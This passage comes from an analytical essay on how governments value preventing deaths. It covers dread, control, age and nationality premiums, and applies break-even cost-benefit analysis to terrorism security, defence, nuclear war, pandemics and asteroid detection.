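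To measure the two effects separately, the researchers interviewed 157 residents of Newcastle upon Tyne, aged 30 to 50, in small groups. Each person had to choose between small increases in two risks, both starting at 50 in 60 million. The researchers then made the increase in the less feared risk larger until the person switched. Someone who would accept an extra 500 in 60 million risk of a road death to avoid an extra 50 in 60 million risk of cancer minds cancer ten times as much as a road death.

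| Deaths compared | Value of preventing the cancer death, relative to the road death |
|---|---|
| Both in 2 years, cancer after a year's illness | 9.3 |
| Both in 10 years, cancer after a year's illness | 9.8 |
| Both in 10 years, each after one to two weeks' illness | 0.94 |
| Cancer in 10 years, road death in 2 | 0.81 |
| Cancer in 25 years, road death in 2 | 0.28 |

When the cancer death and the other death followed equally short illnesses, people no longer considered the cancer death worse, so the premium seems to come from the illness rather than the word "cancer". A ten-year delay cancelled the premium, and a 25-year delay reversed it.

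The Newcastle participants valued preventing a cancer death at 9.3 times a road death at the same date, but at only 0.28 times if the cancer death was 25 years away and the road death two. This implies that they discounted future risks at about 16% a year. The American figures of Van Houtven and colleagues imply about 3.5%, and Hammitt and Liu estimated 1.5% in Taiwan. An official who combined the ninefold premium with the 3% rate that American agencies often use would value preventing the later cancer death at nearly five times the road death. The Newcastle sample was small and came from one city, and the true premium for deaths at the same date could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18.

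Dread could still explain much of the 58-fold gap in median cost per life-year between toxin controls and injury prevention. Tengs and her colleagues had already discounted later deaths, so the relevant dread premium is the one for deaths at the same date. The Newcastle premium of about 9.5 leaves a sixfold gap, and the premium of roughly 3.6 implied by the American survey leaves a 16-fold gap.

Dread seems to matter much less when death is quick. HSE commissioned three studies of the subject, described in its *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, and the first covered causes of instant death, such as road and rail accidents. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that people dread a train crash much more than a car crash, but that this barely changes what they would pay for safer trains. This is probably because they know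 a train is very unlikely to kill them.

### Choice and control

Train passengers, unlike drivers, depend on other people to control the vehicle. After a fire at King's Cross station in London killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground paid for research into whether to value safety on its trains more highly than safety on the roads.

The economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes ran 30 focus groups in 1994 with about 220 people who used both the Underground and cars. An Underground passenger's yearly risk of death was too small to ask about directly, so the researchers asked people to compare two programmes that cost the same. Each would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one in small Underground accidents and the other in small road accidents. Of the participants, 41% preferred the Underground programme, 15% preferred the road programme and 44% thought them equally good. Those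 with a preference then said how many deaths the other programme would have to prevent to be as good.

On average, people valued preventing an Underground death 1.51 times as highly as preventing a road death. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) attributed the difference entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility.

The researchers later decided that their method of averaging the answers was flawed. Suppose half of a group values preventing an Underground death twice as highly as preventing a road death, and the other half values it half as highly. These preferences balance out, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a premium for Underground safety. A method without this flaw reduced the ratio from 1.51 to 1.16.

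In a 1998 survey, 130 people in England and Wales valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Soon afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. Researchers repeated the survey with 150 people around London, and the ratio rose to 1.0, or 1.16 among those who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train.

From 1994 British Rail used the same value for preventing a death as was used on the roads if passengers could largely control the accident risk. For accidents that threatened many people or left them little control, it used 2.8 times that value, a multiple based on expert judgment. In 2002 the transport department valued preventing a road or rail death at £1.14 million, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. The industry's safety body was using £3.46 million for multiple deaths or nearly intolerable risks,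 according to a second answer in Hansard. In 2003 the industry dropped its separate values and adopted the road figure for all rail deaths.

The public cares more about whether victims brought the danger on themselves. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,033 people at home and 1,957 online about this in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*. Jones-Lee and Spackman give the combined results on a scale where preventing the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident counts as 1.

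| Death prevented | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Adult passenger, in a large collision caused by signal failure | 1.18 |
| Adult passenger who trips and falls from a platform | 0.86 |
| Child trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.70 |
| Adult trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.41 |
| Drunk adult who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

The highest value is only 3.6 times the lowest. The researchers recommended using about 40% of the normal value for people behaving irresponsibly or illegally. The rail industry kept a single value because it doubted it could defend an explicit discount in court.

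British law allows a larger premium for people whom a business exposes to danger. Since a court ruling of 1949, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE describes rules of thumb for nuclear plants that allow costs of up to three times the benefits for workers, twice for members of the public at low risk, and ten times for those at high risk. There is a fairness argument for spending more on the few people who bear a high risk for everyone else's benefit, but the factor of ten comes from regulators, not from any survey. Jones-Lee and Spackman would drop the word "gross". The official value of preventing a death has risen about 40-fold in real terms since the 1950s, which weakens the case for adding a large margin to it.

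### Many deaths at once

Officials often assume that people find one accident with 30 deaths worse than 30 accidents with one death each. Analysts have expressed this view by giving an accident that kills N people a social cost proportional to N to the power α. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α is 1.2, a disaster that kills 1,000 people is as bad as about 4,000 separate deaths. For that disaster to be 100 times as bad as 1,000 separate deaths, α would have to be about 1.67.

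The Underground participants did not want a premium for preventing deaths in large accidents. About two-thirds disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Given two programmes that would prevent equal numbers of deaths, 46% preferred the one against small accidents and 23% the one against large accidents. Their answers imply that preventing a death in a large accident is worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident, or 0.79 times by the better averaging method. Even after Ladbroke Grove, only 23% of the participants in that survey thought the chance of a large accident was a good reason to put rail safety first, up from 20% in 1998.

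For accidents with about 30 deaths, these answers and the 1.18 for signal failures imply an α between 0.93 and 1.05. But some participants doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because each has a unique and unpredictable cause. That doubt may partly explain their preference for preventing small accidents, so the survey may understate how much they minded large ones.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject formulas of this kind altogether. They argue that an accident matters partly as a signal of future trouble. A train crash that kills many people may teach engineers little about trains, while a small accident at a new kind of plant may suggest that nobody understands the technology. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter rules and heavy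 costs for nuclear power.

Some accidents lead to closed plants, abandoned investment and public alarm. An analyst can estimate these costs and add them to the benefits of prevention. They are a good reason to spend more on preventing such accidents, but they do not make the deaths in them worth more. If an accident also reveals a real danger, the value of that knowledge should be subtracted from the costs of the accident.

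None of these surveys asked about disasters on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. A disaster that killed a tenth of a country's people could also destroy the hospitals, farms and government on which the survivors depended, and a disaster that killed everyone would prevent all later generations from being born. Answers about a train crash with 30 deaths are almost no guide to how much more people would pay to avoid such disasters.

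### Age and severity

British departments use the same value for preventing a death at any age in order to treat people equally, although evidence that Jones-Lee and Spackman cite shows that people's willingness to pay for safety falls after middle age. But the Treasury also recommended a single value for each year of life, and Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues point out in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* that the two are incompatible. Under 2018 guidance, preventing a death was worth £1.6 million in 2010 prices and a year of life was worth £60,000.

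Without discounting, these values agree only for someone with about 27 years left to live. By the value per year, saving a newborn with 80 years ahead would be worth £4.8 million, and saving an 85-year-old with six years ahead £360,000. The first figure is about 13 times the second, or between 5 and 6 times if future years are discounted at 3%. Either value is defensible, but a department that used whichever favoured its own programme would create an unjustified price gap.

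NICE gives extra weight to severe illness. Under a rule introduced in 2022, it compares the QALYs patients can expect under existing care with those of people of the same age and sex who do not have the disease. If patients lose at least 18 QALYs to the disease, or at least 95% of what they would otherwise have, each QALY gained from a new treatment counts as 1.7. If they lose 12 to 18 QALYs, or 85% to 95%, the weight is 1.2. Only fairly young patients can lose 18 QALYs, but the percentage test lets older people with a rapidly fatal disease qualify too.

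NICE's severity weight of 1.7 raises the top of its usual threshold from £35,000 to £59,500 per QALY. NICE has worked out how much more to pay when a condition is severe in more detail than any other body, and its rules allow less than double the usual limit.

### Lives abroad

Richer people pay more for safety. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, compared estimates from around the world and found that the VSL rises by about 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. Britain's transport department assumes a 1% rise when it updates its own value.

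Suppose incomes in a poor country are a fiftieth of those in the United States, where the health department uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.1 million. If the VSL rises by 0.55% for each 1% rise in income, the poor country's VSL is about $1.6 million. If it rises by 1%, the poor country's VSL is $282,000, which is still 40 times GiveWell's estimate of about $7,000 per death averted by malaria nets. Income alone would explain the whole 2,000-fold gap between $14.1 million and $7,000 only if the VSL rose by almost 2% for each 1% rise in income.

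A poor country's government has good reason to spend less per life, since its citizens would have to give up food and schooling to pay for more safety. A rich donor has much less reason to spend less on them. The people at risk would rather have the nets than the $7,000, since they value the reduction in risk at 40 times that amount. Governments also don't use income to justify spending less on their own poorer citizens. British and American officials value a poor citizen's life the same as a rich one's, although the rich would pay more for the same reduction in risk.

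The remaining justification is nationality. Taxpayers fund their government to protect them, and citizens owe each other things they do not owe strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. Most people accept some version of this argument. It supports giving citizens some priority, but its defenders seldom say how much. Parents may spend far more on their own child than on a neighbour's, but we would still expect them to ruin a coat to pull the neighbour's child from a pond.

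### Sunstein, Slovic and the public's judgment

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and the psychologist Paul Slovic have long disagreed about how far governments should follow public feeling about these differences.

Slovic's case rests on surveys in which experts and members of the public rated the riskiness of many hazards. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that experts' ratings closely followed yearly deaths. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk also reflected the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Slovic concluded that the public had a richer idea of risk than the experts and that its concerns were legitimate. But in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein warn that when people's perceptions are faulty, efforts to protect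 them are likely to be misdirected.

Sunstein thinks error plays a much larger part. He argues that people often fear a hazard because an example is vivid, and overlook how unlikely the hazard is or what it would cost to remove. He thinks governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes, and that cost-benefit analysis helps officials tell the two apart. He accepts that some ways of dying are worse than others, and in 1997 he was among those who suggested that safety might deserve a higher value where people feel dread or lack control.

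In 2006 Slovic, Dan Kahan and two colleagues replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* that people's fears express their views of what a good society looks like. If so, letting experts decide would remove those views from politics while appearing only to correct errors. Sunstein answered that people who overestimate a danger because of their values are still wrong about its size.

They disagree mainly about how much of the public's extra fear would remain if people had accurate information. The British surveys help to answer this, because the researchers told people the size of the risks and let them discuss the choices. People then wanted little or no premium for lack of control or for large accidents, which suggests that the premiums officials had paid did not reflect the public's considered values. But the experts whom British Rail consulted had chosen the 2.8 multiple, so experts can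 also misjudge what the public wants. The premium for a long fatal illness remained large after a session of almost two hours, which favors Slovic's view on that point. Jones-Lee worked on nearly all of the British studies, so this evidence comes mostly from one circle of researchers. It covers trains, roads and cancer but not nuclear power or terrorism.

### A test for an unexplained difference

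The UK government's *Managing risks to the public*, a guide for officials, recommends basing values on evidence and allows them to vary with context. The same approach can separate defensible price gaps from unexplained ones. Anyone defending a gap should be able to name the feature that makes one death worse or one person's claim stronger, and to show that people still care about it once they know the size of the risks. The government should also pay the premium wherever the feature occurs. For example, a rail operator that pays more to prevent large train crashes has to explain why the same premium does not apply to coach crashes.

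The premium must also be large enough to explain the gap in cost. Dividing that gap by the largest premium the evidence supports gives the part that is still unexplained.

| Comparison | Gap | Largest supported premium | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Rail's higher value and the road value, 1994 | 2.8 | 1.5 for lack of control | 1.9 |
| Toxin controls and injury prevention | 58 | 9.5 for illness before death | 6 |
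| Heart transplants and sickle cell screening | 670 | 1.7 for severity | 390 |
| American health department's VSL and malaria nets | 2,000 | 50 for income | 40 |

When several features apply to the same hazard, their premiums multiply. A hazard that kills after a long illness, in large accidents that the victims could not control, might justify a price about 17 times as high (9.5 × 1.5 × 1.18). Including the largest premium for age would bring this close to 100 times, but only if the higher-priced hazard killed infants and the lower-priced one killed very old people. Cancer, which has the largest premium in the surveys, mostly kills older people.

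The unexplained part may also come from errors in the estimates, since two analysts can differ 20-fold on the cost of the same measure. Errors and uncounted benefits to nature could explain the sixfold gap for toxin controls, but not the 390-fold gap for heart transplants. Adjusting for age would widen the transplant gap, because the screening it is compared with saves newborns. A preference for fellow citizens could explain the 40-fold gap for malaria nets, but a government that defends the gap this way has to accept that it values one of its own citizens as much as 40 people abroad.

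## What is spent on war, terrorism, pandemics and asteroids, and what it buys

To test for an unexplained price gap between two hazards, we need the cost per life saved for each. That cost is very uncertain for rare disasters such as world wars and pandemics, because if fifty years pass without one, nobody can tell whether the preparations prevented it or it was never going to happen.

History is a poor guide to how likely a disaster is. In the 1990s the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated that asteroids kill a few thousand people a year on average. Most of that average comes from very rare impacts that would kill a large part of humanity. There is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone, according to Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam*.

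The effect of spending is even harder to estimate when the danger comes from people because, unlike asteroids, they can react to it. Terrorists who find airports well guarded may attack a train, and a government that sees its neighbour buying missiles may buy more of its own.

### Break-even analysis

When a measure's cost recurs every year and a disaster would destroy property as well as lives, the break-even calculation becomes:

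Required fall in annual probability = annual cost ÷ value of losses

After hijackers killed about 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the US aviation regulator required airlines to install reinforced cockpit doors on more than 6,000 planes. In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimate that the doors cost $40 million a year. Their later article, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), puts the losses from an attack like that of 2001 at $200 billion.

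$40 million ÷ $200 billion = 0.0002

The doors are worth their cost if they lower the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.02 percentage points, or one attack every 5,000 years. An official can judge whether this is plausible without knowing exactly how often hijackers would try. If hijackers would otherwise succeed once in 200 years, the doors have to stop one in 25 of those attacks, and if they would succeed once in 20 years, one in 250.

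The US health department values each life saved at $14.1 million. At that value, a programme must avert 71 expected deaths a year for every $1 billion it spends annually if the lives saved are to match its cost. The same test can be applied to submarines, vaccines and telescopes, but it leaves out property damage and everything else people care about, so a programme that fails it may still be worth having.

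### American homeland security

US federal spending on homeland security rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009. Mueller and Stewart calculate that, in 2010 dollars, annual spending was about $50 billion higher in 2009 than in 2001. They add $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments, for a total increase of $75 billion a year.

Mueller and Stewart consider this a low figure. American intelligence operations cost $80 billion in 2010, according to their *Evaluating counterterrorism spending*, but they count only the part of the growth in intelligence spending that they attribute to domestic security. They also leave out private security, passengers' time in airport queues, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The increase came to more than $1 trillion over the decade when private security, queues and other indirect costs are included, but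 not the wars.

They estimate the benefit by multiplying the number of attacks a year that would succeed without the security measures, the loss from each attack, and the share of the risk that the new spending removes. They assume that older police work and a more alert public remove 50% of the risk and that the new spending removes another 45%. Then they calculate how many attacks would make the benefit equal $75 billion.

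| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Small bombing, like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| Larger bombing | $1 billion | 167 a year |
| London transport bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | About 1 a year |
| Nuclear explosion at a port | $1 trillion | 1 in 6 years |
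| Nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal, New York | $5 trillion | 1 in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart write that the new spending would have to stop all 1,667 small bombings, but by their own formula it would stop 45% of them, or 750 a year. At $100 million of damage each, preventing 750 attacks saves $75 billion, which equals the new spending.

Even 750 attacks a year, or two a day, would be far beyond anything in the historical record. In the years after 2001, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. Mueller and Stewart put an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 3.5 million a year, which is roughly 90 deaths a year nationally. If the country would otherwise suffer one attack like the London bombings every year, each dollar of the new spending would bring three cents of benefit.

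The Department of Homeland Security made little attempt to do this calculation itself. Mueller and Stewart found only one numerical estimate of risk reduction in its published documents. When the department ranked possible targets, it often added a score of up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, so a target that nobody would ever attack could rank above one that terrorists were certain to attack. Congress's auditors asked the department for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would significantly burden its resources.

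### Air marshals and cockpit doors

Averages over a whole budget can hide measures that work very well. Stewart and Mueller looked for such measures by comparing reinforced cockpit doors with the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers in plain clothes on some flights. Both are meant to prevent a repeat of the 2001 hijackings.

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without new security, hijackers would repeat the 2001 attack once every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. They also assumed that intelligence, screening and other checks before boarding would prevent half of these deaths. They divided the other half equally among three defences on the plane: cockpit doors, air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back. Each would remove 16.67% of the risk if it was present on every flight. Officials said that marshals covered "more than 5 percent" of flights.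 Stewart and Mueller assumed 10% because the service tries to choose riskier flights, so they estimated that marshals remove 1.67% of the risk.

| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

Air marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved as hardened cockpit doors. Both protect the same passengers from the same kind of death, so differences in dread, control, age or nationality can't justify any of the gap.

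Changing the assumptions changes the cost per life saved but not the ranking of the two measures. If checks before boarding prevented 80% of the deaths instead of 50%, the doors would cost $2 million per life saved and the marshals $450 million. If the checks prevented none, the figures would be $400,000 and $90 million. Even if the marshals were the only defence that worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved, because nine flights in ten would have no marshal on board.

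The third defence on the plane is resistance by passengers and crew, which costs nothing. Before 2001, they cooperated with hijackers because most hijackings ended in negotiation. Now they expect to die if they do nothing, and they have fought back several times, for example against a man with wooden stakes who tried to enter the cockpit of an Australian flight in 2003.

*Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) extended the comparison to armed pilots and to secondary barriers, which block access to the cockpit while its door is open. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a proposal to cut the marshals' budget by 75%, double the programme that trains and arms pilots, and add the barriers. It estimates that a dollar spent on marshals brings less than ten cents of benefit.

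### Weak points in the estimates

Stewart and Mueller had no data on how much of the reduction in risk to credit to doors and how much to marshals, so they divided the credit equally. Their finding about the marshals holds despite this, since it depends mainly on how few flights the marshals cover. Deterrence could weaken the finding more, because hijackers don't know which flights have marshals, and a few marshals might discourage attacks on all of them. Stewart and Mueller mention this possibility but think that low coverage reduces the deterrent effect.

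Counting only lives also makes the marshals look worse than they are. If a repeat of the 2001 attacks would cost $200 billion, marshals costing $900 million a year have to lower its yearly chance by 0.45 percentage points to break even. Assuming one such attack every ten years, they lower it by 0.17 points, so each dollar brings 37 cents of benefit. The marshals still fail the test, but by much less than $180 million per life suggests. If they covered 20% of flights and the checks before boarding did nothing, their benefits would cover their cost. But one such attack every ten years is a very high estimate, and at one every 50 years the benefit falls to about seven cents per dollar.

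The analysis of the whole $75 billion has a different weakness. Attacks may be rare because security works, so the record of recent decades cannot show how many there would be without it. Mueller and Stewart respond by asking how many deaths the security measures would have to prevent to be justified on safety grounds. By a common convention, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 borders on unacceptable. Terrorism would reach that level without the security measures only if they were preventing more than 3,000 American deaths a year. Mueller and Stewart argue that the toll would have been far lower even if every plot the authorities exposed after 2001 had succeeded.

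They also cite insurance prices. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on it below 1 in 30,000. The federal government had agreed to bear part of insurers' losses from terrorism, which weakens this evidence because the premium did not have to cover the full risk.

The most serious doubt is about which losses to count. The attacks of 2001 led the United States into wars that cost $150 billion in 2009 alone. Mueller and Stewart accept that if another attack would start a war as expensive as the one in Iraq, the new spending would break even by preventing roughly one such attack every 30 years. That rate is not absurd, since one such attack has already happened. They reply that the government should plan to avoid overreacting, which would be far cheaper than guarding everything. This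 is good advice to a president, but an official who expects the next president to ignore it has a reason to spend more on prevention.

They give a similar answer about nuclear terrorism. If a nuclear explosion in New York is likely enough to justify the spending, the money should go to preventing nuclear terrorism, but most of the $75 billion went to other things. This seems right to me for only part of the budget, because general intelligence work can uncover a nuclear plot as well as a small bombing.

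Airport security can also cause deaths. Longer queues and higher costs lead some passengers to drive short distances instead of flying, and driving is much more dangerous. One study that Mueller and Stewart cite estimates that this causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year. If hijackers would otherwise kill 300 people a year, even perfect protection against them would save fewer lives than that. Airport screening also prevents bombings, so the comparison does not prove that it does net harm.

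### Defence

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), governments spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025, or 2.5% of the world's economic output and $352 per person. The United States spent $954 billion, a third of the total. China came next with an estimated $336 billion.

Congressional negotiators agreed on $838.7 billion for the main American defence bill for fiscal year 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026). For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion, about 3.22% of national output. Neither figure includes nuclear weapons programmes or military construction, which Congress funds through other bills. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, and a stopgap law holds the Pentagon's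 spending at existing levels until 11 December (Hadley, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, 2026).

To break even on lives alone, the $1,072.7 billion budget would have to avert about 76,000 expected American deaths a year. If the danger is a war that would kill 10 million Americans, the budget would have to lower the yearly chance of that war by 0.76 percentage points, or about 1 in 130. Someone who believes that a disarmed United States would face at least that much extra risk can justify the whole budget by American lives alone.

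Congress, however, is deciding how much to add to the military budget, not whether to have armed forces. The Senate's bill is $234 billion larger than the 2026 bill, although the true increase is smaller because the Pentagon also received one-time money outside the 2026 bill. To be worth spending, an extra $234 billion would have to lower the yearly chance of the same war by another 0.17 percentage points, or about 1 in 600. We can learn very little about whether it would from the case for the first few hundred billion dollars, and no record of past wars is long enough to detect a change that small.

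The extra money could even make war more likely. Armed forces prevent wars by convincing rivals that they would lose more than they gained by attacking. But a rival may see the same forces as preparation for an attack and arm itself in response, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. SIPRI attributes much of the military spending of Algeria and Morocco to their long-standing tensions with each other. It links the build-ups in Japan and Taiwan to China's growing power, while the United States spends partly to deter China and China is modernising all its forces. These figures don't show how much of the spending prevents war and how much provokes more spending.

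Deterrence is also hard to observe. If a country spends heavily and nobody attacks it, the spending may have deterred an attack, or nobody may have wanted to attack. A country that is attacked may have spent too little, or no amount it could afford would have been enough. Ukraine spent 3.7% of its output on defence in 2016, a larger share than the United States did, and Russia still launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

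Even a perfect estimate of the deaths averted by defence spending would leave out much of its purpose. Ukraine spent 40% of its output on its armed forces in 2025. Ukrainians who support this want to keep their territory and govern themselves, and they accept deaths in battle to do so. According to SIPRI, the United States wants to maintain its military dominance in the Western Hemisphere, and it also spends money on protecting allies. Pursuing these aims may save lives in the long run in some cases and cause deaths in others, including deaths of foreigners, which American cost-benefit analyses usually don't count.

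American officials could still follow the British practice of comparing different ways to reach a given military objective. *Defense, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $35.6 billion for air and missile defence in the Senate's bill. For that money, officials could ask which interceptor stops the most missiles per dollar. This would show whether the money is buying protection efficiently, but not whether the country would be safer spending it on something else.

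### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons raise the same problem with far higher stakes. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. If a nuclear war killed 100 million Americans, the loss at $14.1 million per statistical life would be $1,410 trillion, about 46 times the country's yearly output.

$9.9 billion ÷ $1,410 trillion = 0.000007

The submarines would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of nuclear war by 7 in a million. Each American would then be paying about $29 a year to cut their risk of dying by 2 in a million.

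Supporters have a good argument that the submarines lower the risk. Because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them, a president who receives a false warning of attack has less reason to launch missiles at once. Critics of nuclear modernisation can answer that new weapons encourage rivals to build more, which leads to more warnings, crises and chances for error. Either effect could easily change the yearly risk by more than 7 in a million. If the submarines raised the risk by that amount, they would do $9.9 billion of harm a year on top of their cost.

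Break-even analysis gives a clear answer when the losses are small. If spending has to prevent 1,667 small bombings a year to break even, it clearly fails, because there are not that many attacks. When the losses are enormous, the required change in probability becomes too small for anyone to confirm or rule out, so nearly any measure with a plausible rationale will pass. The method can still help officials choose between measures. A hotline between two governments, or better locks on nuclear material, may cost a thousandth as much as a fleet of submarines, so an official who thinks the hotline does even a hundredth as much good should fund it first.

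The yearly chance of nuclear war is uncertain too. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so estimates rest on judgments about past crises and false alarms. If such a war would kill 100 million Americans, a 0.01% yearly chance means 10,000 expected deaths a year, and a 1% chance means a million.

### Pandemics and biological weapons

The record of deaths from pandemics is better, though still short. The 1918 influenza killed more than 500,000 Americans, and Covid-19 killed more than a million. Together, that averages about 14,000 deaths a year over the 108 years since 1918, ignoring smaller pandemics. The same calculation in 2019 would have given about 5,000. Because one event nearly tripled the average, both figures are rough.

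Still, 14,000 deaths a year is about 150 times the roughly 90 that Mueller and Stewart's figure implies for terrorism. Each extra $1 billion a year for pandemic preparedness would have to avert 71 expected deaths to break even, or about 0.5% of the average toll. By the same measure, the $75 billion added for homeland security would have to avert about 5,300 deaths a year, nearly 60 times the average toll from terrorism. The comparison is somewhat unfair to homeland security because it leaves out the property damage and economic disruption that terrorist attacks cause, but pandemics also cause economic damage.

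The United States divides its pandemic preparedness money among agencies that fund vaccine research, stockpiles, disease monitoring and hospital planning. The sums rise and fall with public alarm, as they did after Covid-19. The effects of some of these activities are much easier to measure than others. Researchers can estimate the value of a faster vaccine because they know roughly how many people a disease kills each week and how well vaccines work. Suppose that keeping factories ready would speed up a vaccine enough to save 100,000 Americans in a pandemic that comes once every 50 years. That would save an expected 2,000 lives a year, worth up to $28 billion a year at the official value of a life.

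Disease monitoring is harder to assess. If officials detect an outbreak early and isolate the patients, it ends with a few deaths. Many outbreaks end that way without any help, so nobody can say which would have become pandemics, and officials who prevent one may have little to show for their work.

The same is true of efforts to prevent deliberate outbreaks. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate to check that members comply. Suppose inspections would cost $10 million a year and a biological attack would kill a million Americans. Lowering the yearly chance of the attack by less than 1 in a million would be enough to justify the cost. As with the submarines, nobody can show whether inspections would do this. A government with a secret weapons programme might deceive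 the inspectors, and small laboratories are easy to hide. But inspections are much less likely than new missiles to provoke a rival into building more weapons, so they are less likely to make things worse.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are a rare case where scientists have measured both the threat and some of the effect of spending. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Astronomers have now found more than 96% of them, according to the Global Challenges Foundation.

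Once astronomers have found an asteroid and calculated its orbit, they nearly always learn that it will not hit the Earth for at least a century, and in the unlikely case that it will, governments have time to act. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* cites a 2010 National Research Council report that put the remaining risk at the equivalent of fewer than 100 deaths a year, down from the few thousand that Chapman and Morrison had estimated. Scientists also revised their estimates of what impacts would do, which explains part of the drop, but the search removed most of the danger from the largest asteroids.

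NASA is now looking for smaller asteroids. Congress has told it to find at least 90% of those 140 metres or wider, which could destroy a large region. NASA's main project for this is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due to launch by June 2028. It will cost $1.2 billion, according to The Space Review.

Most of NASA's planetary defence budget goes to the NEO Surveyor telescope. NASA (2025) asked for $304.2 million for planetary defence in fiscal 2026, including $266.3 million for the telescope. Congress then gave the telescope $300 million (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). For 2027, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46% but kept the telescope (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). A House committee wants to give it at least $283.7 million (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). Spending is at a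 peak because the telescope is being built. NASA's 2025 plan had the planetary defence budget falling from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028.

An estimate of the cost per life saved therefore has to compare the telescope's whole cost with many years of benefits. Suppose its discoveries lower expected deaths for 30 years, which count as about 20 years after discounting at 3%. The cost per life saved then depends on how much of the remaining risk those discoveries remove.

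| Expected deaths averted a year, worldwide | Cost per life saved | Cost per American life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.2 million | $30 million |
| 10 | $6 million | $150 million |
| 1 | $60 million | $1.5 billion |

If deaths in every country count, the telescope is a bargain if it removes half of a risk of 100 deaths a year, and its cost per life saved is still within the official American value of a life if it averts only five. If only American deaths count, it would cost about $15 million per life, roughly the official value, even if it removed the entire risk, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population. So the United States is paying for a project that is worth its cost mainly because of its benefits to other countries, or for reasons besides expected deaths, such as science, prestige and the property that an impact would destroy.

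These estimates are probably too favourable in one respect, because the figure of 100 deaths dates from 2010. Ground-based telescopes have kept finding asteroids since then, so less of the risk remains. Warning also saves lives only if people can act on it. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) argues that progress in discovery, prediction and deflection means people could prevent an impact if they had enough warning. If deflection failed, they could still evacuate the area where a smaller asteroid was going to land.

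### The threats compared

The expected deaths in this table are much less certain than the budgets. The figures for nuclear war and pandemics come from the illustrative calculations above, and those for terrorism reflect existing protection.

| Threat | Annual spending | Expected deaths a year | Marginal cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | $838.7 billion in the main US defence bill for 2026; $2,887 billion worldwide in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, and more spending could raise the risk |
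| Terrorism | $75 billion a year more in the US in 2009 than in 2001 | About 90 Americans | Known roughly for some measures: $800,000 for cockpit doors, $180 million for air marshals |
| Nuclear war | $9.9 billion in 2025 for one class of US missile submarine | 10,000 to 1 million Americans, if the yearly chance is 0.01% to 1% | Unknown, and more spending on weapons could raise the risk |
| Pandemics | Divided among several US agencies | About 14,000 Americans, from the record since 1918 | No settled figure; $1 billion a year breaks even at 71 deaths averted |
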